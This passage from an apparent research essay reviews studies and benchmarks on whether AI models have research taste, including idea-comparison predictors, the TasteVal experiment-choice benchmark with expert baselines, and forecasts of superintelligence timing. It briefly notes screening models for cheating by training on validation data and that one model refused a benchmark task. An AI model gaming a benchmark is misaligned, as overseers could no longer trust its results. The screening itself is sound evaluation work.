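Here *a* is how much taste a company gains from each experiment, *g* is the growth rate of *S*, and *d* is how quickly taste loses value as software improves. As before, progress depends on *T* × *X*. If *a* and *X* stay fixed, the growth rate of *S* eventually becomes proportional to *S*^(−*β*/2). Progress therefore still slows for any positive *β*, but less than it would without learning from experiments.

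Progress can still accelerate if AI also gets better at learning from experiments. If *a* is proportional to *S*^*j*, the growth rate is proportional to *S*^((*j* − *β*)/2), so progress accelerates when *j* is greater than *β*. This resembles the AI Futures Model's condition, except that the ability to learn from each experiment, rather than taste itself, has to improve fast enough. Forecasts based on Sourbut's account therefore depend on how the sample efficiency of AI systems changes as they become more capable. He lists this among the main unknowns, along with how far taste carries over to new problems.

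### Where the two accounts disagree

Past trends don't easily distinguish the two accounts. AI companies have been running more experiments, and their models' effective compute has also grown, so both accounts predict that taste should have improved. Their predictions differ when the number of experiments grows but effective compute doesn't, or the reverse.

Suppose a company trains a much larger model but has the same compute for experiments and no new research records to train on. The AI Futures Model predicts that the larger model will have better taste, because effective compute has risen. Sourbut's account predicts an improvement only to the extent that the larger model learns more from the same records or reasons better about them. If the company instead runs twice as many experiments with the same AI, research effort doubles in the AI Futures Model, but the AI's taste doesn't immediately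 change. On Sourbut's account, the AI's taste should also improve if it can learn from the results.

A thousand copies of an AI working on 50 experiments can pool what they observe, but they still have only 50 results to learn from. Experimental compute then limits both how many ideas a company can test and how quickly its AI develops the judgment to choose among them.

The accounts also differ on how well taste carries over when the field changes. The AI Futures Model gives an AI the same taste whatever it is working on, so an AI at the level of the best human researcher should stay there when its company adopts a new way of training models. Sourbut would expect it to lose some of its advantage until it had seen enough experiments with the new method. Human researchers would lose some of theirs too, so the outcome would depend on whether the AI or the humans relearned faster.

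Researchers could test this by asking successive AI models to predict the results of two sets of experiments, one using methods common in their training data and the other using methods developed later. They would have to match the two sets for difficulty, for example by checking how well experienced researchers predict each. If the gap in accuracy between the sets stayed large as the models improved, that would support Sourbut's view. If newer models did about equally well on both without having seen any experiments with the new methods, that would support the AI Futures Model's use of a single scale.

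## Predicting which of two ideas will work

The objection's fifth premise is that current AI systems lack research taste. The narrowest skill that would count against this premise is predicting, from descriptions of two methods, which will score higher on a given benchmark. Researchers can check the prediction without relying on anyone's opinion by running both methods and comparing the scores. But this skill is only a small part of choosing an experiment, since someone else has already supplied the ideas and the benchmark.

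In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) introduced what they describe as the first benchmark for predicting which of two research ideas will work better. One item describes two ways of jailbreaking a language model, or getting it to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The predictor has to say which method wins on more of three named tests.

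### Pairs from published papers

Wen and colleagues took their pairs of ideas from papers at conferences on language, machine learning, vision and robotics. A language model read each paper's results and summarised the competing methods without mentioning how they scored. Papers often describe rival methods briefly or unfavourably, so the model summarised those from the papers that introduced them. Wen and colleagues compared methods only within the same paper, because experiments in different papers may use different settings. They dropped ties and pairs with results on fewer than three tests.

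The language model made mistakes, most often about whether a high score is good. For instance, a high rate of successful attacks is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers, and the rate of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking. This left 1,585 pairs for testing, and Wen and colleagues used another 6,000 for training. At least one method in every test pair came out after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

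Wen and colleagues' system first searches for earlier papers related to the two methods, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. It then passes the summaries to a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the 6,000 pairs with known winners. The system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% with the same search results, and the reasoning model o3 did about as well. The same training raised the much weaker GPT-3.5 only from 45% to about 54%, which is some evidence that superficial cues in the pairs don't give away the winner.

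The scoring rule affects what these numbers mean. Language models often favour whichever idea comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores about 25%. A model with a consistent preference unrelated to which idea works, such as one for descriptions with more commas, gives the same answer in both orders and scores about 50%. A score of 52% could come from such a preference, or from real skill combined with some inconsistent answers, so it doesn't establish Wen and colleagues' claim that the untrained models are no better than random guessing. To score 77%, a model needs real information about which method wins, though it may not understand why.

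### The comparison with experts

To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged the pairs on each of five topics, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority verdict was right for 48.9% of the pairs, and the system was right for 64.4%. Taking only the best researcher on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those researchers by their answers to the same pairs, so this figure is too high.

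The system's 77% and the experts' 48.9% are not comparable, because the experts saw only 45 pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset. On those pairs, the system got 29 right and the experts got 22. A consistent guesser would get 29 or more right about 4% of the time, so the system probably has some skill on these pairs, but the sample is too small to show how far ahead of the experts it is.

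The experts' answers also look much like guesses. On average, each expert agreed with the majority of their five-person group 75% of the time, compared with about 69% if all five had tossed coins. Like the grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, the experts had little shared sense of which idea was better.

### Shortcuts the system might use

Researchers usually compare a new method with older ones, and the new method usually wins. A predictor could therefore do well just by spotting the newer method. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing the system's accuracy on pairs in which the newer method won with its accuracy on pairs in which it lost, and the two were about equal. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions made little difference. The system slightly favoured longer descriptions.

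Wen and colleagues then had a language model look for further shortcuts by comparing ideas the system preferred with ideas it rejected. Across 289 possible shortcuts, the system's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% on pairs where it gave the wrong one. The system apparently relies on such features to some extent, especially on how complex or specialised an idea is, but it usually picks the better idea even when they favour the worse one. Wen and colleagues accept that it may use other shortcuts they did not find.

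These checks cannot correct for bias in the published record. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, and they seldom publish methods that fail. A laboratory choosing its next experiment has to judge many ideas that would never lead to a paper, and the system may be less accurate on those than on published methods.

### Why ideas look better on paper

Testing a predictor on unpublished ideas takes a lot of work, because someone has to carry out the ideas. Researchers at Stanford University did this in two stages. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 NLP researchers each proposed a new way of prompting language models, and a system built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their source, and 79 researchers then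 scored them blind.

The reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84. They also found the AI ideas more exciting and about as feasible. However, 37 of the 49 researchers had thought of their idea on the spot, so the human ideas were not their best work. The reviewers also did not agree much with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two halves and compared which ideas each half placed near the top or the bottom, the halves agreed 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. The best language model judge matched the reviewers 53% of the time.

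For the second stage, described in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a human or an AI.

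The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same 43 ideas before and after the work.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended slightly behind the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas' scores also fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

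Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would be exciting if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed when a project lacked comparisons with stronger methods or needed a lot of computing. Some AI proposals had impressed people with plans that were too expensive to carry out. One promised that native speakers of several languages would judge the results, but the researcher who received it used a language model instead, which a later reviewer counted as a weakness. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas, though leaving those ideas out did not change the conclusions.

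Part of the fall probably comes from which ideas the researchers happened to receive. The 24 AI ideas had averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, against about 5.5 for AI ideas in the first stage, while the 19 human ideas had scored slightly lower than human ideas in general. This made the gap between AI and human ideas unusually wide, and some of it would have closed in any second round of scoring. But this effect is too small to explain most of a fall of nearly two points.

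The scores before and after the work were also nearly unrelated, with correlations for overall quality of −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. The samples are small, but there is no sign in them that experts reading proposals could tell which would turn out well. In the selection formula, *r* would be close to zero. The AI system also had fewer candidates than it seemed, because only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated per topic were distinct.

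Wen and colleagues tested their system on ideas from this project before anyone had published them, so it could not have seen the results. They paired each idea with the established method it was meant to beat. Excluding ties, the system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6%. A consistent guesser would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Always picking the established method might also have done well if most of the new ideas failed. So the result is encouraging, but much weaker evidence than the 77% on published methods.

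### Whether training can supply the judgment

Published results provide a reliable training signal for comparing methods, which open-ended judgment seemed to lack. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used this signal to train much smaller models. They collected 11,488 pairs from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a website that ranked methods by their results on particular benchmarks. Each pair concerns a single benchmark, so one method can beat another on one benchmark and lose to it on a different one.

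Mule and colleagues' main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The table gives its accuracy and GPT-5's on three sets of pairs. Mule and colleagues also required the model to choose the right idea in both orders of presentation, so guessing at random each time scores 25%.

| Model | NLP leaderboards | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
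|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25% | 13% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77% | 46% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71% | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61% | 46% | – |

The small model probably beat GPT-5 on the NLP leaderboards because its training included over 10,000 examples of which method won. It had also learned to answer consistently. After training, versions of Qwen3-8B gave the same answer whichever idea came first for more than 85% of the pairs.

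The test data also resembled the training data. Mule and colleagues put no idea in both sets, but the sets cover the same years and many of the same leaderboards. A model could therefore learn which kinds of method tend to win on a given leaderboard. That knowledge is useful, but applying it requires less foresight than judging methods that appeared after the training data ended, as Wen and colleagues' system had to.

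In the other fields, which included speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the trained models scored 46–49%, about the same as GPT-5. A fixed but useless preference would score about 50%, so these results don't show that the skill carries over. Wen and colleagues built their pairs in a different way and also covered vision and robotics, yet a model trained only on NLP scored 67% on them. This is more convincing evidence of transfer, but only within AI research.

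Training models to explain their choices was less successful. When Mule and colleagues rewarded correct predictions, one version stopped giving reasons. The version that did best on the other fields often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. A model can apparently learn to predict which idea will work without learning to give reasons that would help a researcher improve an idea.

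### Newer models without special training

By October 2026 the best general models could make useful predictions without any such training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked three models for 288 changes to small machine-learning programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds. Half were meant to improve the program's score, and half to lower it while still looking like reasonable proposals. Five models then read the code and each proposed change and predicted the new score.

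Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. The weakest model, Kimi K3, was right for 69%. Opus 5.5's predictions correlated about 0.7 with the measured changes, which puts it between the two best judges in the earlier selection table. These predictions were about changes to a known program rather than comparisons of two published methods, so they don't measure progress since 2025. But they show that untrained models can sometimes do better than guessing.

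The correlation would probably be lower in practice. Half of the changes were deliberately bad, which spread out the outcomes and made them easier to tell apart. Researchers mostly choose between ideas that all look promising. The programs also ran for 15 minutes at most, and Bansal and colleagues tried each change only once. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2 standard deviations. This is a serious weakness if a few large improvements account for most progress.

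### How many experiments a filter saves

Suppose one idea in ten works, so a laboratory that picks at random runs ten experiments for each success. It now runs only the ideas that pass a filter, which judges working and failing ideas equally well, with accuracy *a*. The number of experiments per success becomes

1 + 9 × (1 − *a*) / *a*

The table shows what happens to 100 ideas, 10 of which work.

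| Accuracy of the filter | Ideas it passes | Working ideas among them | Experiments per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 64% | 38.8 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 77% | 28.4 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 82% | 24.4 | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 14.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

With a filter that is 77% accurate, a company that can run 50 experiments would get about 14 successes, compared with 5 without the filter. It would need about 176 distinct ideas to find 50 that pass the filter, and AI copies could help supply them.

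A filter that is 77% accurate can raise the hit rate at most about 3.3-fold. If only one idea in a hundred works, the company still needs about 31 experiments per success. The filter also rejects 23% of the working ideas. That loss is small when good ideas are plentiful and roughly equal in value, but it could be large if one of the rejected ideas was the breakthrough.

A laboratory can't use the accuracy from the published tests directly in the formula, because every pair in those tests contains a winner, while nine in ten ideas in this example fail. A filter that rejected every idea would be right 90% of the time but find no working ideas. The laboratory would need to know the filter's accuracy on working ideas and on failing ideas separately.

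Finding the best of several ideas is also harder than choosing between two. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, found that an untrained model given a report on the data picked the better of two machine-learning programs 61.5% of the time. In a related test, it picked the best of five 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Even this weak judgment helped in practice. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten candidate programs at a time and uses the model's predictions to choose one to run. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best performance in about a sixth of the time a similar agent without the filter needed, and its results against human competitors were 6% better on average. Running the programs on development data picked the program that did better in the final test only 72% of the time. The model's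 predictions beat guessing by about half as much, but took seconds instead of hours.

### The choices already made

All the pairwise tests require the model only to recognise the better of two ideas that someone else thought of. Bansal and colleagues also asked models to propose improvements themselves. Claude Fable 5.1's ideas raised the score 88% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra's and 52% for Kimi K3's. These hit rates are far above one in ten, but Bansal and colleagues had deliberately started from mediocre programs, which left plenty of room for improvement. A program that experts had refined for years would be a much harder test.

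The benchmark is also fixed in advance. A model that perfectly predicts which form of sparse attention will score higher may still not help researchers choose a question or decide whether the benchmark measures what users need.

Experiments that could go either way are often the most informative, so the idea most likely to work is not always the best one to test. A filter that passes only ideas likely to work would tend to reject these experiments.

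## Choosing experiments when the problem is given

A researcher working on a problem must devise each experiment, learn from its result and choose the next one before the computing power runs out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published by P-Zero Research, compares AI models with human experts on this whole sequence. It fixes the problem and the measure of success, so it tests the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results, but not the choice of question.

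### Separating choice from execution

The benchmark divides the work between two agents. The Researcher is the model or person under test, and describes experiments in words without writing code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip widely used in AI) and reports the results. The Coder isn't told whether a person or a model is giving the instructions. Since every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in the results should come mainly from the choice of experiments.

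This only works if the Coder makes no research decisions. Its instructions forbid it to fill important gaps in an experiment's description, explain results or suggest next steps. Two other language models check the messages, one in each direction. The first rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that dictate how to write the code, and the second rejects reports that contain research advice.

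Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published a similar, unused task. The Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The Coder trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts new text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, and much of the pool is spam, menus and cookie notices.

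A sensible first experiment gives each language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher then has to decide whether to spend the next few hours filtering out spam, changing the balance between languages or reordering the documents. The real tasks also include training language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts.

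Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on the chip and 120 hours of real time. Thinking between experiments doesn't count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and sees each result's score on a validation set, but the final score comes from separate test data that only the Coder can access.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert's result, especially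 since each model's result is an average over six attempts.

### Compute saved and score reached

The *compute multiplier* is the compute the expert uses to reach a score divided by the compute the model uses to reach it. If the expert takes 40 hours of chip time and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model never matches the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that uses all 40 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 10 has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25.

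The AI Futures Model measures taste in nearly the same way, so the result could be used directly in a forecast. But each run has one chip and does one experiment at a time, so the 40 hours are serial. A multiplier of 2 therefore means reaching the score in half the time on the same hardware, which doesn't imply that a company could get the same result in the same time with half as many chips.

The *performance multiplier* places the model's final score on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's final score gets 1. A model that improves on the weak solution half as much as the expert did gets 0.5, and one that improves on it one and a half times as much gets 1.5. The multiplier does not depend on how quickly the model got its result.

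Comparing a model's compute directly with the expert's does not work well when their scores are far apart. All models that end below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, and improvements beyond the expert's best score would not raise a model's multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date: GPT-4, the experts (dated as if they were Opus 4.8) or Opus 5.0. They then multiply the results of these comparisons to relate each model to the experts. If Opus 5.0 needed half as much compute as the experts, and a newer model needed half as much as Opus 5.0, the newer model's multiplier would be 4. The figures for the newest models are calculated this way, so they are partly indirect.

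### The best model against the experts

The table gives results for some of the 20 models in the main comparison, with 95% confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
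| Best expert attempt | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level with less than half the compute. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the chip and all the AI agents involved. An expert's attempt cost about 30 times as much, $9,123, most of which was salary. For problems that are small, well defined and easy to score, this is strong evidence against the objection's fifth premise, that AI lacks research taste.

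The size of the lead is much less certain. Multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task, so a different set of eight tasks could have given quite different averages. The intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 include 1, so either could be worse than the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but leaving that task out for everyone changed its multiplier only from 2.30 to 2.25.

The experts worked differently from the models. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was less protected against mistaking luck for progress. The experts seem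 to have kept an advantage in interpreting results, even though the best models matched or beat them overall.

Recent models also make better use of a long time limit. Older ones such as o1 often spent the whole attempt adjusting the settings of their first working solution. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after 30 hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Two checks make it less likely that the setup produced these results. A model can raise its score by breaking the rules, for example by training on the validation data. Jaffe and Sherburn used another AI model to look for such cheating, confirmed its findings by hand and discarded the solutions that broke the rules. That model found no cheating in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Astra or Opus 5.0.

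The other check tested whether the division of labour holds a model back by hiding the code from it. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its compute multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 with a separate Coder. The difference could easily be due to chance, and doing both jobs cost about half as much.

### Why only one measure accelerates

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change in pace. So whether AI's choice of experiments is improving faster than before depends on the measure.

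The two measures can diverge because the last improvements to a solution often take the most work. Suppose an expert gets half of their final improvement in 4 hours and 71% of it in 8, but needs the full 40 hours to get all of it. Suppose also that three models come out 7.3 months apart and their final scores double every 14.6 months.

| Model | Performance multiplier | Hours the expert needed | Compute multiplier |
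|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.71 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1.00 | 40 | 1.0 |

The score rises by 41% each time, but the compute multiplier first doubles and then rises fivefold. The second increase is larger because the models in this example reached the range of scores in which the expert made slow progress and a slightly better result takes many hours of computing, not because they started to improve faster.

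The benchmark's results roughly fit this pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier about tripled while the compute multiplier rose about tenfold. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by only about 60%, while the compute multiplier rose eightfold.

Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated the analysis using only the first part of each attempt, when scores presumably still rise quickly. With a shorter budget, the compute multiplier's recent doubling time gets longer, while the performance multiplier's falls from 14.6 months at 40 hours to 10.5 months at 5 hours. The invented example would predict the direction of both changes. Slowing progress within each attempt is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the acceleration, though these results don't prove it.

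The chained comparisons and the newest models don't fully explain the acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts, or varied the method in other ways, the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. When they left out the two newest models, the evidence for a change of pace was weaker, with the change appearing in 82% of their resampled datasets instead of at least 91%. But all these checks use the compute multiplier, so they can't show whether the models' underlying skill sped up.

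The compute multiplier is still the right measure for a company that wants to know how much computing power better choices would save. But the company can't assume that the saving will grow at the same rate on other problems, because that depends on how quickly results improve with more computing. The claim that Opus 5.5 is ahead of the experts is safer than the claim that progress has accelerated, because the model leads on both measures, while the evidence for acceleration comes only from the compute multiplier.

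### Improving a score that someone else chose

Every Researcher in the benchmark is given a score to improve. A critic could therefore say that the benchmark measures optimisation rather than taste, because much of the judgment in research goes into deciding what would count as progress. Someone studying whether a model is honest, for example, must decide what to measure before any experiment can raise or lower a score.

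The disagreement is partly about what "taste" means. Under the broad definition that *TastyBench* uses, taste includes deciding which experiment will reveal most about a given problem, and the benchmark clearly tests that. The more serious criticism is that the results may not carry over to research without a reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn share this doubt. Scoring on their tasks usually takes under ten minutes and involves little randomness, and they name as a limitation that the tasks don't include choosing the problem.

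They tested part of the criticism by withholding the score on four tasks. The Researcher had neither the validation data nor the scoring method, and knew only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts had the score throughout, so the lower figures probably underestimate how well the models would compare with experts who also lacked it.

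The models nearly always responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data were often poor predictors of the final score. Designing a useful measure of progress takes judgment, and the newer model seems to have had more of it. But there was still a hidden score, and the task description hinted at what it might be. The experiment tests whether a model can guess someone else's aim, which is easier than deciding what aim is worth having.

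The solutions were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some followed an existing recipe, some combined known methods and some substantially changed a known method. None of these submissions contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. Because an AI model did the labelling, the categories may not match what specialists would call new.

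The experts did not invent new methods either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. So the models didn't beat the experts by being more original, and the benchmark provides little evidence about which would do better on a problem that required a new idea.

How much this matters depends on what ordinary AI research consists of. Favaro and Clark argue that most progress comes from scaling things up and fixing what breaks, and a model good at adapting known methods could do a lot of that work. But Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress on the benchmark may slow if the gains from tuning and combining known methods run out.

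### Thinking longer instead of testing more

Thinking doesn't count against the 40 hours, so the benchmark can also show whether more reasoning makes up for a shortage of experiments. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort.

Jaffe and Sherburn then required the model to generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could wait idly during an experiment. On six tasks, this version cost 53% more than the ordinary version at maximum effort and was 1.38 times as efficient. The 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero. The model often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It also searched the literature more widely.

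Oliver Sourbut suspects that such reasoning has sharply diminishing returns until new results arrive. In these results, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum more than doubled the multiplier, which suggests that the returns can be large at first. The returns beyond maximum effort are unclear.

They also suggest a use for AI labour when experiments are scarce. The company with 50 experiments a month could have its AI systems think much longer about each one. However, Jaffe and Sherburn tested one model reasoning for longer, and a thousand copies reasoning separately might mostly repeat one another.

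More reasoning could help by improving predictions, since an experiment with a predictable result isn't worth running. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts at four tasks and asked models to predict the validation scores. The models could see the earlier experiments from the same attempt and their results. A simple strategy is to predict that the score won't change. Even the best possible predictor would make some errors, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results.

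The models have closed about half the gap between the simple strategy and the best possible predictor. If the trend continued, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. The best models can therefore match or beat experts at choosing experiments even though they are still fairly poor at predicting exact results. They may not need exact predictions if they can recognise which experiments would be informative.

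### What the trend would mean for forecasts

The AI Futures Model uses an estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves as its general capability grows. Its creators had inferred this rate from other abilities. On the new benchmark, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-5.2. Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings imply a doubling about every 8 points.

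Replacing his figure with theirs, Jaffe and Sherburn found large changes in the forecast.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's settings | With the benchmark's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The forecast is so sensitive because a taste-only singularity requires *k*, the rate at which taste improves with effective compute, to exceed *β*, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Going from 8 points per doubling to 4.6 makes *k* about 1.7 times as large. In the median case from December 2025, where *β* was 0.315, the same proportional increase would raise *k* from 0.248 to about 0.43. Each doubling of taste would then take about 83% as long as the one before, instead of 121%.

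Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their first assumption is that the recent rate will continue. The 95% interval for that rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's original figure of 8. Before GPT-5.2, a doubling took 15.7 points, about half as fast as he assumes. The change in the forecast therefore depends entirely on models released within about nine months, and on the measure that accelerated.

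The exercise also assumes that the parts of research taste outside the benchmark, such as choosing the question, improve equally fast. The benchmark provides no evidence for this. If those parts improve more slowly, the new figures are upper bounds.

The estimate also depends on skill growing as quickly in frontier research as on these tasks. AI companies run many experiments at once, on far more than one chip. A longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a larger cluster allows more experiments in each round, and a model could be better at using one than the other. Jaffe and Sherburn think skill at using parallel experiments probably grows faster, which would make their estimate too cautious, but they did not measure this.

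Other limitations could make the figures too low. The models' attempts cost far less than the experts', so a larger budget for reasoning or better software around the models might improve their results. AI companies may not yet be training models specifically to choose experiments well.

Kokotajlo and two other creators of the AI Futures Model, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, supported the benchmark's design. That helps explain why its measure fits their model so well. It also means the benchmark is not an independent test of whether one number can represent taste.

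The second exercise adds taste to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had used it to conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain itself. If taste doubles every 4.6 index points, each point has the same effect as about 16% more experimental compute. Progress then sustains itself if each point also has the same effect as at least about 23% more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this last figure at 16% to 35%, so most of their range is above the threshold.

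This holds only if AI directs every experiment and the company spends no research money on people. If a third of the spending goes to human researchers, only values in the upper half of the range are enough. If experiments also take more than about 30% of spending, no value in the range is enough.

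## Judging proposals as experts judge them

A research question has no validation score, and nobody finds out what the questions that weren't pursued would have yielded. Tests of how well AI models judge questions or whole proposals therefore use expert preferences or later citations as ground truth. These can show whether a model's judgments match those of researchers in the field or predict what the field will use, but work that turns out not to matter can do well on either measure.

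### Getting experts to agree

Baig and colleagues built *TASTE* from proposals for AI safety research, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which questions might have motivated these proposals and then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help if a system's defences do well in tests but new kinds of attack still get through.

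Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals. Four of them scored each set of three proposals on a scale from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated how confident they were. Each then discussed the set with a partner and revised the scores. In total, a researcher spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

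Baig and colleagues tested whether these judgments were meaningful by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. The table shows how often they preferred the same proposal. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
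|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement before discussion was 53%, barely better than chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers, almost the same as between two reviewers of NIH grants. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement. It rose to 68% only for judgments that researchers had discussed and still held with strong confidence, based on 58 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the discussions apparently did more than cancel out random errors.

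For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs. These rules left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

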